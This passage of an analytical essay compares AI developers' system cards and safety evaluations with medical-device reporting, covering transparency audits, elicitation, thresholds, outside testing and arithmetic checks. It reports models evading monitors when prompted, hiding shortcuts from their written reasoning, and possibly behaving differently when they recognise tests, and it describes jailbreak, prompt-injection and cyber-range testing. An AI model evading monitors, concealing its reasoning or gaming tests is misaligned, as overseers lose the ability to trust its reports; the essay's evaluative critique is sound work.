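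Other revisions are harder for readers to trace. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies changed the text of nine files but kept the same address or version label. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog for four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three older texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

### Audits of what the cards cover

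The broadest audit of developers' disclosures scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. This drop overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the team added harder questions and several new companies. Zhu also interprets the index's successive editions as showing a decline after an initial improvement. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

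*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to score the online information about 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total. For each item, such as jailbreak tests or energy use, the software searched the web and passed the results to three language models. Each language model labelled the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label counted. The items have different weights, which add up to 100.

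The 50 models lost the most points on the items for tests of deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each item is worth four points per model, so the most they could lose on it was 200. On average, the models earned 26% of the available credit for deception, 38% for hallucinations and 42% for child safety. Some were vision models, for which a test of deception may be as inapplicable as a sensitivity figure is for a scanner.

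The scoring is the weak point. If the web search misses a passage, all three language models will mark the item as absent, and a majority vote can't correct that. Mamirov and colleagues describe running the software on several kinds of model as validation, but this shows only that the software works on different documents. They report no error rates like those Li's team measured for GPT-4.1. The article is also unclear about what was scored, since the text refers to 23 items and the table lists 36.

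The two audits scored xAI very differently. The *Atlas* by Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders, at about 80%, whereas the index gave it 14 out of 100. A company can collect many points in the *Atlas* by naming its model, describing inputs and outputs, and discussing familiar safety topics. None of the *Atlas*'s items covers monitoring after release or results by language. The index gives points for disclosing facts about data, computing power and use that companies prefer to keep private.

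Mamirov's team also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65% had some information on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, often without much depth. Across the cards, information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, which makes any automated count of missing sections less reliable.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines effects other than the catastrophic risks that the state laws concentrate on. It compares 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later evaluations, many by academics and nonprofits. The developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental effects. Outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly, which they can do because anyone with access to a model can test how it treats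 different groups, but only the developer knows where the training data came from.

### From patients to prompts

The terms used for devices need some translation before they fit a system card:

| Medical device | General-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Patients and images in the test | Prompts, tasks, languages and users |
| Scanner or hospital | Product settings, such as safeguards, tools and reasoning effort |
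| Reference standard | The person, rule or program that decides whether an answer is acceptable |
| Subgroup result | Result for one language or group of users |
| Prospective study | Trial with real users, or monitoring after release with published results |

Recent system cards from three developers cover similar dangers, and all report some testing by outsiders. In the table below, OpenAI's topics come from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and its outside testers come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published ten weeks earlier. For Anthropic, both come from the outline of its latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who regularly reviews these documents.

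| | OpenAI, GPT-6 and 6.2 | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biology, cyberattacks, autonomy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control |
| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | METR | Separate sections on external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |

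Test results are better evidence when the tester is named, because readers can look for the tester's own report. But the name doesn't show who chose the questions. Brundage and colleagues note that outside testers usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the work's scope, timing and publication.

Companies also disclose bad results more readily in these documents than device makers do in FDA summaries. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed far fewer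 shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Hard prompts and familiar attackers

OpenAI describes the test population for GPT-6 Astra in some detail. One set of safety tests uses difficult conversations based on real ones from its products. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. This resembles a device test with extra ill patients, and the same kind of adjustment applies:

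failures per conversation from hard cases = share of conversations that are hard × failure rate on hard cases

Suppose a model fails on 5% of the hard prompts. If one conversation in 100 is that hard, the model fails in about one of every 2,000 conversations. If only one in 10,000 is that hard, it fails in about one of every 200,000. A reader who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

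OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models had handled poorly. This favours a newer model, because even one that is no better overall would fail on somewhat different cases. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to trick a model into giving harmful help. It had designed those prompts to defeat older models, so it expected the older models to score worse.

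The reference standard is OpenAI's own safety policy, so an answer counts as safe if the policy does not disallow it. The company cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change.

The product settings also vary between tests. OpenAI ran the main safety tests on the model alone, without the additional safeguards in its products, but it had the protections for under-18s in place when it tested them. Testing the model alone shows what happens if the product's safeguards fail. Results for the complete product are more useful to a parent or a school.

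Some of the tests are better separated from training than others. In the jailbreak tests with a fixed set of prompts, half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data, which is roughly what external validation means for a device. For hidden instructions in web pages or emails, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These attacks may have been new to the model, but OpenAI generated them with GPT-Red, an approach it also uses in training. The separate tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, are therefore more informative about attackers whom OpenAI has not imitated.

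### Languages and age groups

The under-18 tests are the closest thing to subgroup results in the GPT-6 Astra card. They cover six topics, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and OpenAI reports an improvement over the previous model on all six. But they don't compare teenagers with adults. OpenAI wrote separate prompts for these tests and applied stricter rules, so a lower score for teenagers than for adults would not show that the model treats teenagers worse.

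No heading in the card's first nine chapters concerns performance by language. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon organizes its misuse chapters by type of danger, and none of their headings mentions a language or a group of users. Sections could still include results for particular languages, but readers can't easily find them.

Google has reported on languages in shorter cards, in a form that hides differences between the languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, has one line for safety "across multiple languages", which gives a change of +0.1% from the previous model and the comment "non-egregious". If this is a change in the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over ten languages with equal numbers of prompts, the rate could have fallen by 0.5 percentage points in nine languages and risen by 5.5 points in the tenth. A reader also needs the starting rate,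 because a rise of 0.1 points is small if the rate was 5% but doubles it if it was 0.1%.

This should be easy to fix, because a developer that tests in ten languages already knows the language of each prompt. Prompts are also easier to add than patients from rare groups, so small samples are a poor excuse for leaving out a widely spoken language.

### Evidence from real use

OpenAI reports on several tests that draw on real use. One examines answers that users had flagged as false. Another simulates deployment with tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. Across more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

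In device terms, both are closer to retrospective studies, because the company ran a new model on requests that already existed. The coding tasks also came from inside OpenAI, where users are probably more skilled than the public and more alert to strange behaviour. The results are still valuable because the tasks are real and the sample is large, but they don't show what happens when a person reacts to the new model's mistakes or relies on them. The card's table of contents also lists "adversarial user simulations" for one set of mental health tests, and these have the same limitation.

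*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its latest models, gives thinner evidence on users, about as strong as a doctor's rating of an ultrasound probe. It reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier versions, but not how many testers there were or how they made the comparison.

Monitoring after release is the closest thing to large-scale prospective evidence. OpenAI says it will monitor GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, and Google's report has a section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement. Descriptions published at release can't include the results of this monitoring. The GPT-6 Astra card's change log runs to September 29, almost four weeks after publication. It lists corrections, clarifications and additional products, but no findings from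 monitoring.

### Borrowed methods and later corrections

Some cards leave out a method because an earlier card described it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card for the evaluation approach, and that card refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, from May. This avoids repetition and is harmless if Google tested all three models in the same way. But as with a chain of predicates, readers have to follow the documents back to learn what the latest claim is based on, and they could easily miss a change in the method.

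Developers also correct cards after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after the release because it had misconfigured the test. It also removed a chart it considered confusing. Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The two products have different safeguards, so a reader of the original could have attributed results to the wrong one.

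Both companies listed these corrections in dated change logs, which is better practice than replacing the file without notice. Google's index of model cards gives one date per card, usually marked "updated", and doesn't describe what changed. Anyone who quotes a figure from a system card should therefore record the version's date as well as the model's name.

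## Whether a system card's results support its safety claim

Developers publish test results partly to justify releasing a model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists several kinds of safety claim, including that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that its safeguards are adequate. A claim that the model lacks an ability usually rests on an argument like this:

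1. The test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. The testers tried hard enough to bring that ability out.
3. The version they tested matches the one the company is releasing.
4. The model scored below a stated threshold.
5. A model below that threshold could not cause serious harm.
6. So the model is safe to release.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that breaks into a test network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had too little time. A low score is also evidence only about the danger tested, so a low score on weapons questions is no evidence that a model is safe for teenagers.

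### What the test measures

Many cyberattack tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, moved on to simulated company networks because the puzzles are unrealistic, fairly simple, and barely represent the monitoring that a real attacker would face.

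To judge a test, a reader needs to know what its tasks look like, and preferably to see an example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the cards included a sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's private 33-question test on biological weapons measured knowledge of textbook facts or planning and reasoning.

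The format of the questions can also change the result. On a virology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, OpenAI had its models choose one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader of the system card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI broke no rule, since it had disclosed the format and ran its test before SecureBio published its recommended method.

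### Bringing out the full ability

A model's test score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities, including the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. The o3 card describes test results as a "lower bound for potential capabilities", but Reed and colleagues found no full description of the elicitation in any of the three cards.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of cards from 2025, gives examples of how much elicitation can matter:

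- Meta's model scored 5% on one set of cyberattack tests. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and got 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

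AI Lab Watch describes its examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be but not how large it usually is. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, even with better elicitation, but the published test was not a good reason to believe it.

Allowing extra attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of passing a test. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, partly because it expected that such a model could easily be improved. It later gave its models a single attempt at AI research tasks. The right number of attempts depends on the danger being tested. Someone who can easily check each answer can keep trying, but an intruder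 whose first failure sets off an alarm may get only one chance.

The tools a model is given can affect its score as much as the number of attempts it gets. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A card that gives a model's score without such software may therefore understate what a customer could soon do with the same model.

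AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview are a better example of reporting. The model attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI also plotted progress against the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), up to 100 million. Readers can see from the chart whether the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

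### Whether the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in real use = rate in tests ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises three-quarters of them as tests and behaves well in all of those, it misbehaves in 4% of the rest. That 4% is probably a better estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use. A system card should therefore report how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and whether the results changed when the testers made the tasks more realistic.

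Even then, a model may notice a test without writing that it has, just as Google's accidentally penalised model took shortcuts without mentioning them. A count of the times a model mentions being tested would be even less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, because its reasoning is harder to monitor.

Reporting standards are only starting to cover the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes awareness of the test among the things testers should address before they run it. But none of the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist Reed's team used, covers it.

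### Which version the testers used

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the improvement from three. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Anyone relying on the first set of results would have underestimated the model.

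To judge whether test results apply to a released model, a reader needs to know exactly which version was tested, when it was tested and what changed before release. A developer could also rerun a few of the most important tests on the final version. Without these details or reruns, a low score for an early version is weak evidence about a released model that has had more training.

The tested product may also have different safeguards from the released one. Testing with safeguards off is the cautious choice for measuring ability, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for an inability.

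### Thresholds and baselines

A score means little without a comparison. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

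Google said it considered Gemini safe because the model did not yet consistently get people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. That may well have been true, but as AI Lab Watch points out, the only results in the card were the six multiple-choice tests, which can't establish it. Beating experts on such tests doesn't prove that a model can help a beginner make a weapon, which also takes practical skill, but a score well below the experts' would have been much better evidence of safety.

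Companies also define their thresholds in words that don't translate directly into a score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that developers differ substantially in how they turn thresholds into tests. In 2025 OpenAI said its models were not dangerous at cyberattacks because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level puzzles. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been sufficient.

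Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but AI Lab Watch complains that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. Anthropic also changed how it used one test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said models now scored too high on a set of biology questions for the test to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the same test and didn't mention the earlier statement. If a company sets its thresholds before testing and publishes them, readers can at least see when it changes its mind.

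Small tests add uncertainty. If the danger threshold on a 33-question test is 80% and a model gets 24 right (73%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 85%, so the model's true ability could be on either side of the threshold. Google labelled its confidence intervals on the virology test and OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but Google left out the human scores that the other two gave.

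Difficulty labels can also mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside company's tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't reflect difficulty for this model very well. A claim that the model is safe because it failed every elite challenge would depend on the "elite" label, which may not reflect danger either.

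### How the cards score

Reed's team graded the three cards against STREAM, which all three researchers had helped to write. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives (for example, some are for tests graded by people and others for tests graded by software), so at most 23 apply to any one test. The researchers counted a criterion as at least partly met if the card gave the minimum information.

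OpenAI's o3 card met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. But the companies had different strengths, and together the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved considerably by copying the others. None of the cards met the remaining seven, which included a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

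The review is small and covers only question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It leaves out experiments in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, which can give more direct evidence of danger. The researchers chose cards that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so other companies were probably doing worse. The researchers also thought reporting was improving, and cards from late 2026 may score higher.

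Reuel and colleagues looked at many more results in less depth. They assembled about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models, mostly from general tests rather than safety tests. The records for 96.5% of the distinct results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 combinations of model and test. In those cases, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

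Some of these gaps may exist because the team took many scores from leaderboards and existing databases, and so might have missed settings described in long PDFs. Its comparisons between organisations avoid much of this problem. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than five percentage points in 94 of 181 cases (52%). This is a good reason not to rely on a single published score just below a threshold.

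### Why cards leave things out

Developers have some good reasons to keep system cards brief. Test questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous, and a published question can end up in the next model's training data, which makes the test easier. Details of how testers elicited a model's capabilities could help attackers or competitors. A company may also reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than fix a pass mark months in advance, because testing methods are still new and the mark may turn out to be wrong.

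These reasons don't cover everything that Reed's team found missing. A developer reveals nothing sensitive by stating the number of questions or copying the human scores from a test's original publication. It can publish one sample question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. It can also say, without committing to a formula, what kind of result would have worried it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent organisation that can publicly confirm that the testing was sound.

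### What outside testers add

Outside testers can bring out abilities that the developer missed, as METR did with Claude Sonnet 3.6, and they have less reason to want a low score. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart identified safety issues that developers then addressed.

Outside testers' access limits what they can find. As of December 2025, most had only an ordinary user's access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. With minimal access, testers get a list of the safeguards. With substantial access, they also learn how well the filters perform, and with comprehensive access they can test the filters directly. A tester who sees only refusals can't easily tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter is stopping it.

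The length of the testing period also limits what results can show. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model over four days in November 2026. That was enough time because a typical successful run took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours, and a model that needed a week would have looked incapable after four days.

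The developer may also have the right to approve what the tester publishes. Suppose ten outside teams test a model and four find a serious problem. If the developer blocks three of those four reports, readers will see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. Without seeing the contracts, readers can't tell whether the developer had this power.

A tester's independence also depends on money and on its need for the company's goodwill. METR states on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. This disclosure is useful and unusual. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Even an unpaid tester may hesitate to annoy a company whose permission it needs for the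 next test.

### Twelve successes out of twelve

AISI's latest test shows how much the stated conditions matter. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network that is much better protected than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

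Twelve successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is the fastest run, about a third of the typical time. The conditions matter more than either of these points. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones that AISI disclosed:

| Condition | Effect on what the result means |
|---|---|
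| The models' cyber safeguards were off | The test measured ability, not what a public user could obtain |
| Automated protection, but no human or AI defenders | Easier than attacking a company that watches its network |
| An error in the network's setup | The models started from a better position than AISI intended |
| Some Windows protections off, and no security updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than attacking a fully protected, up-to-date network |
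| A small network with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines | Could be easier or harder than a real company |
| No human help, and a limited budget | The models might do better with more support |

The setup error weakens the claim that the models can defeat a network this well protected, because they didn't have to get through all of it. It weakens the comparison between models much less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the newer models are clearly more capable. Readers can separate these two conclusions only because AISI disclosed the error.

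AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Results from one simulated network can't establish the first ability but are decent evidence for the second, though the missing defenders and the setup error leave doubt about how well protected the target was.

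The rating also means that OpenAI can't claim these models are safe because they lack the ability, so the case for releasing them has to rest on their safeguards, which AISI had switched off. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts would still let through at least one of 100 independent attempts 63% of the time, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account first. To judge the release, a reader needs to know how hard testers tried to get past the released product's safeguards, how often they succeeded and how quickly OpenAI detected them.

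## What an outsider can check

Most readers can't run a product themselves, as AISI did with OpenAI's models. They have only the published document, but they can still verify part of it. Verification means that someone other than the company confirms a claim, using evidence that this person can inspect. It has four levels:

| Level | What the checker does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
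| Internal agreement | Compares the statements in one document | Misprints, contradictions, figures from the wrong dataset | An error that the document repeats consistently |
| Recomputation | Recalculates the results from published counts | Wrong calculations, impossible percentages | False counts, patients left out of the count |
| Reproduction | Runs the product again, on the same test or a new one | Scoring errors and, on new data, accuracy that doesn't carry over | Unfavourable tests that the company never mentioned |
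| Inspection | Examines the confidential records as an auditor | Duplicated patients, unreported tests, training on test data | Well-made forgeries, events that nobody recorded |

Anyone with a calculator can try the first two checks. The sample public summary in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance is good practice. It describes a program that looks for "Disease X" in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The FDA invented the program, the patients and the results, so mistakes in the sample aren't evidence about any real product.

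### Comparing a document's own statements

The example describes a test on 25,000 patients at five sites. A careful reader can find several disagreements without doing more than addition:

- The main results table gives the total number of patients as 2,500.
- The five sites' shares of the patients add up to 101%.
- The fact sheet at the end excludes recordings with corrupt or missing leads, but the list of exclusions in the study description does not.
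- The text promises results for each demographic group. There are none by sex, although it states that 49.5% of the patients were men.
- The program's sensitivity is 87% in the comparison with its predicate but 84% in the test.

The last one would matter most in a real filing. The fictitious company cites the 87% sensitivity, measured on data it used during development, to argue that its program is better than the predicate, which has a sensitivity of 82%. The test result of 84% reduces the lead from five points to two and falls within the predicate's confidence interval (78% to 85%). The program might still be equivalent to the predicate, but the claim that it is better would be much weaker.

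### Recomputing the results

These are the counts in the example, with the total corrected:

| | Disease X present | Disease X absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

A reader can recalculate every main result:

- sensitivity = 4,200 ÷ 5,000 = 84%
- specificity = 16,600 ÷ 20,000 = 83%
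- positive predictive value = 4,200 ÷ 7,600 = 55.3%
- negative predictive value = 16,600 ÷ 17,400 = 95.4%

All four match the text. The counts also give a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 56.4% for the positive predictive value. This interval is garbled in the table but correct in the fact sheet. The company had set targets for the lower confidence limits of at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for the positive predictive value. The limits are 82.9% and 54.1%, so a reader can confirm that the program met both targets.

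The development result looks less sound. The company calculated the 87% on 1,800 people, which is 30% of its 6,000 ill development patients. A sample of that size should give an interval of about 85% to 89%. The interval in the example is 83% to 89%, which would be more typical of about 500 patients.

Subgroup results provide another check, because the overall sensitivity must be an average of the subgroups' sensitivities, weighted by the number of ill patients in each. The program's sensitivity was 84.7%, 83.6%, 85.4% and 84.6% on four types of ECG machine. If ill patients were spread across the machines in the same way as all patients, the overall sensitivity would be about 84.6%, but the main table gives 84.0%, or about 30 fewer detected cases. For 84.0% to be correct, more than half of the ill patients would have to come from the second type of machine, which recorded only a quarter of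 all patients. This is possible, but in a real summary it would be reasonable to ask the company about it.

### Percentages that no count can produce

The smallest racial group in the example is Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the 25,000 patients, or 75 people. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the whole test, 15 would be ill. Detecting 12 of those 15 would give a sensitivity of 80.0%, and detecting 13 would give 86.7%. The example gives 83.6%, which is not possible with 15 ill patients.

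The disease might be more common in this group, so there may be more than 15 ill patients. The smallest number of ill patients that can give 83.6% is 55, of whom the program would have found 46. That would put prevalence at about 73%, which is implausible but possible. However, the group's positive predictive value is 56.5%, and 46 correct flags would give 56.8% if the program had flagged 81 people or 56.1% if it had flagged 82. The next combination that gives 83.6% is 51 out of 61, which would require about 90 flagged patients. The group has at most 87 people, even allowing for rounding in the 0.3%, so no set of patients fits both percentages.

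In a real filing, the cause could be a misprint or an undisclosed step, such as averaging results from several sites. The reader couldn't tell which, because the subgroup tables contain only percentages. If the company had published "13 of 15", the reader wouldn't have to reconstruct the counts. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that companies report results as fractions as well as percentages, and account for every patient they tested or left out.

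This check works best on small groups. With 15 ill patients, there are only 16 possible sensitivities, from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15, so a wrong percentage will probably match none of them. With 1,000 or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so the check can't detect errors.

An outsider can use arithmetic to check whether a score in a system card is possible. One run of a 33-question test can't produce a score of 75%, because 24 right answers make 73% and 25 make 76%. A developer that reports 75% must have averaged several runs, given partial credit or left out questions, and should explain which.

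### Impossible results in published research

Checks like these have found many errors in papers. *The GRIM Test* checked averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7, in psychology articles. Of the 71 articles the researchers could test, 36 had at least one average that seemed impossible for the stated number of people.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) extends the idea to sensitivity, specificity and similar measures. The method searches for whole-number counts that could produce all the reported scores at once. If there are none, either a score or the description of the test is wrong. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software for running these checks.

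Fazekas and Kovács report results from three areas of medical research:

- In 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in retinal photographs, about 30% of the scores fitted neither of the two usual ways of counting pixels. Some researchers had counted the black border around the eye, which is easy to classify and raises specificity. The papers had ranked their methods against each other anyway.
- Of ten highly cited papers on skin cancer, seven gave enough detail to check, and five of those had at least one impossible set of scores. In one paper, all 20 sets were impossible. Some of its accuracy figures were higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which can't happen because accuracy is a weighted average of the two.
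- For predicting premature birth, one paper reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 97%. The original dataset had 38 premature births and 262 others, and no way of dividing it into five test groups could give the paper's scores. They became possible only if the researchers had also tested on artificial cases made from the real ones.

The artificial cases closely resemble the real ones, so a program can be trained on a near-copy of a case and then tested on the original. Another team had already found this fault by rebuilding the methods of 11 papers, which took far more work than checking the arithmetic. But arithmetic could confirm the fault only because the artificial cases changed the size of the test set. If a developer trains a program on the test patients themselves, the counts will look normal.

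### Running the test again

To reproduce a result, an outsider needs the product, its settings, and either the original test data or suitable new data. Repeating the original test can reveal a scoring error or an undisclosed setting, but it also repeats any fault in the test itself. Testing on new data can reveal that the program had learned patterns specific to the original patients, but a worse result may also be due to a different mix of patients or a newer version of the product.

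Device makers can often prevent an outside test by withholding the software. Only eight of 25 invited manufacturers took part in the London comparison of retinal products. General-purpose models are easier to obtain, but a second party still rarely repeats a test. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Every record of a test in which a model carries out tasks on its own lacked both the test plan and the limits on the model's time or resources, so an outsider would have to guess them.

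### Opening the records

Even a consistent document can describe patients who don't exist. Medical journals have more experience of this with clinical trials than with AI. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44%. These trials were all submitted to one journal, so the figure doesn't indicate how often AI companies falsify data, but it does show that patient-level records can reveal false data.

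*Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, a review of drugs for inducing labour, gives an idea of what inspectors find. The reviewers asked for the patient data from 18 trials and received it from eight. They excluded three of the eight because the data didn't match the published papers. In one of the three, more than half of the patients had duplicated data. The published averages could have been calculated correctly from that spreadsheet, so recalculating them would not have exposed the problem.

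Patient data alone can't show whether an AI company ran other tests, or which data it used for training. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to have access to training processes, internal decisions and staff. They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, because a developer can alter its system within days of an audit. The public would usually see only a summary or a redacted report, so readers would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and independent, so Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties and rules against companies shopping for a lenient auditor.

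Carefully invented patient data can be statistically plausible, so an auditor who receives only a spreadsheet may not notice that it is fake. Tracing a sample of patients back to their hospital records would be a stronger check.

### Selective reporting and registration

Suppose a program truly detects 85% of cases, and the company tests it on five sets of patients, each with 100 ill people. By chance alone, the best of the five results will be about 89% on average. If the company publishes only that result, the counts and calculations in the summary will all be correct, but the reported sensitivity will be about four points too high.

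The remedy is for the company to file a dated plan in a public registry before the test, stating which patients it will use, what it will measure and what would count as success. A reader can then compare the plan with the report and see whether any registered test went unreported. In draft guidance, the FDA already asks companies to fix their plans before a study and to justify any repeated tests. Registration would mainly help outsiders, who normally can't see those plans because they are part of the confidential submission.

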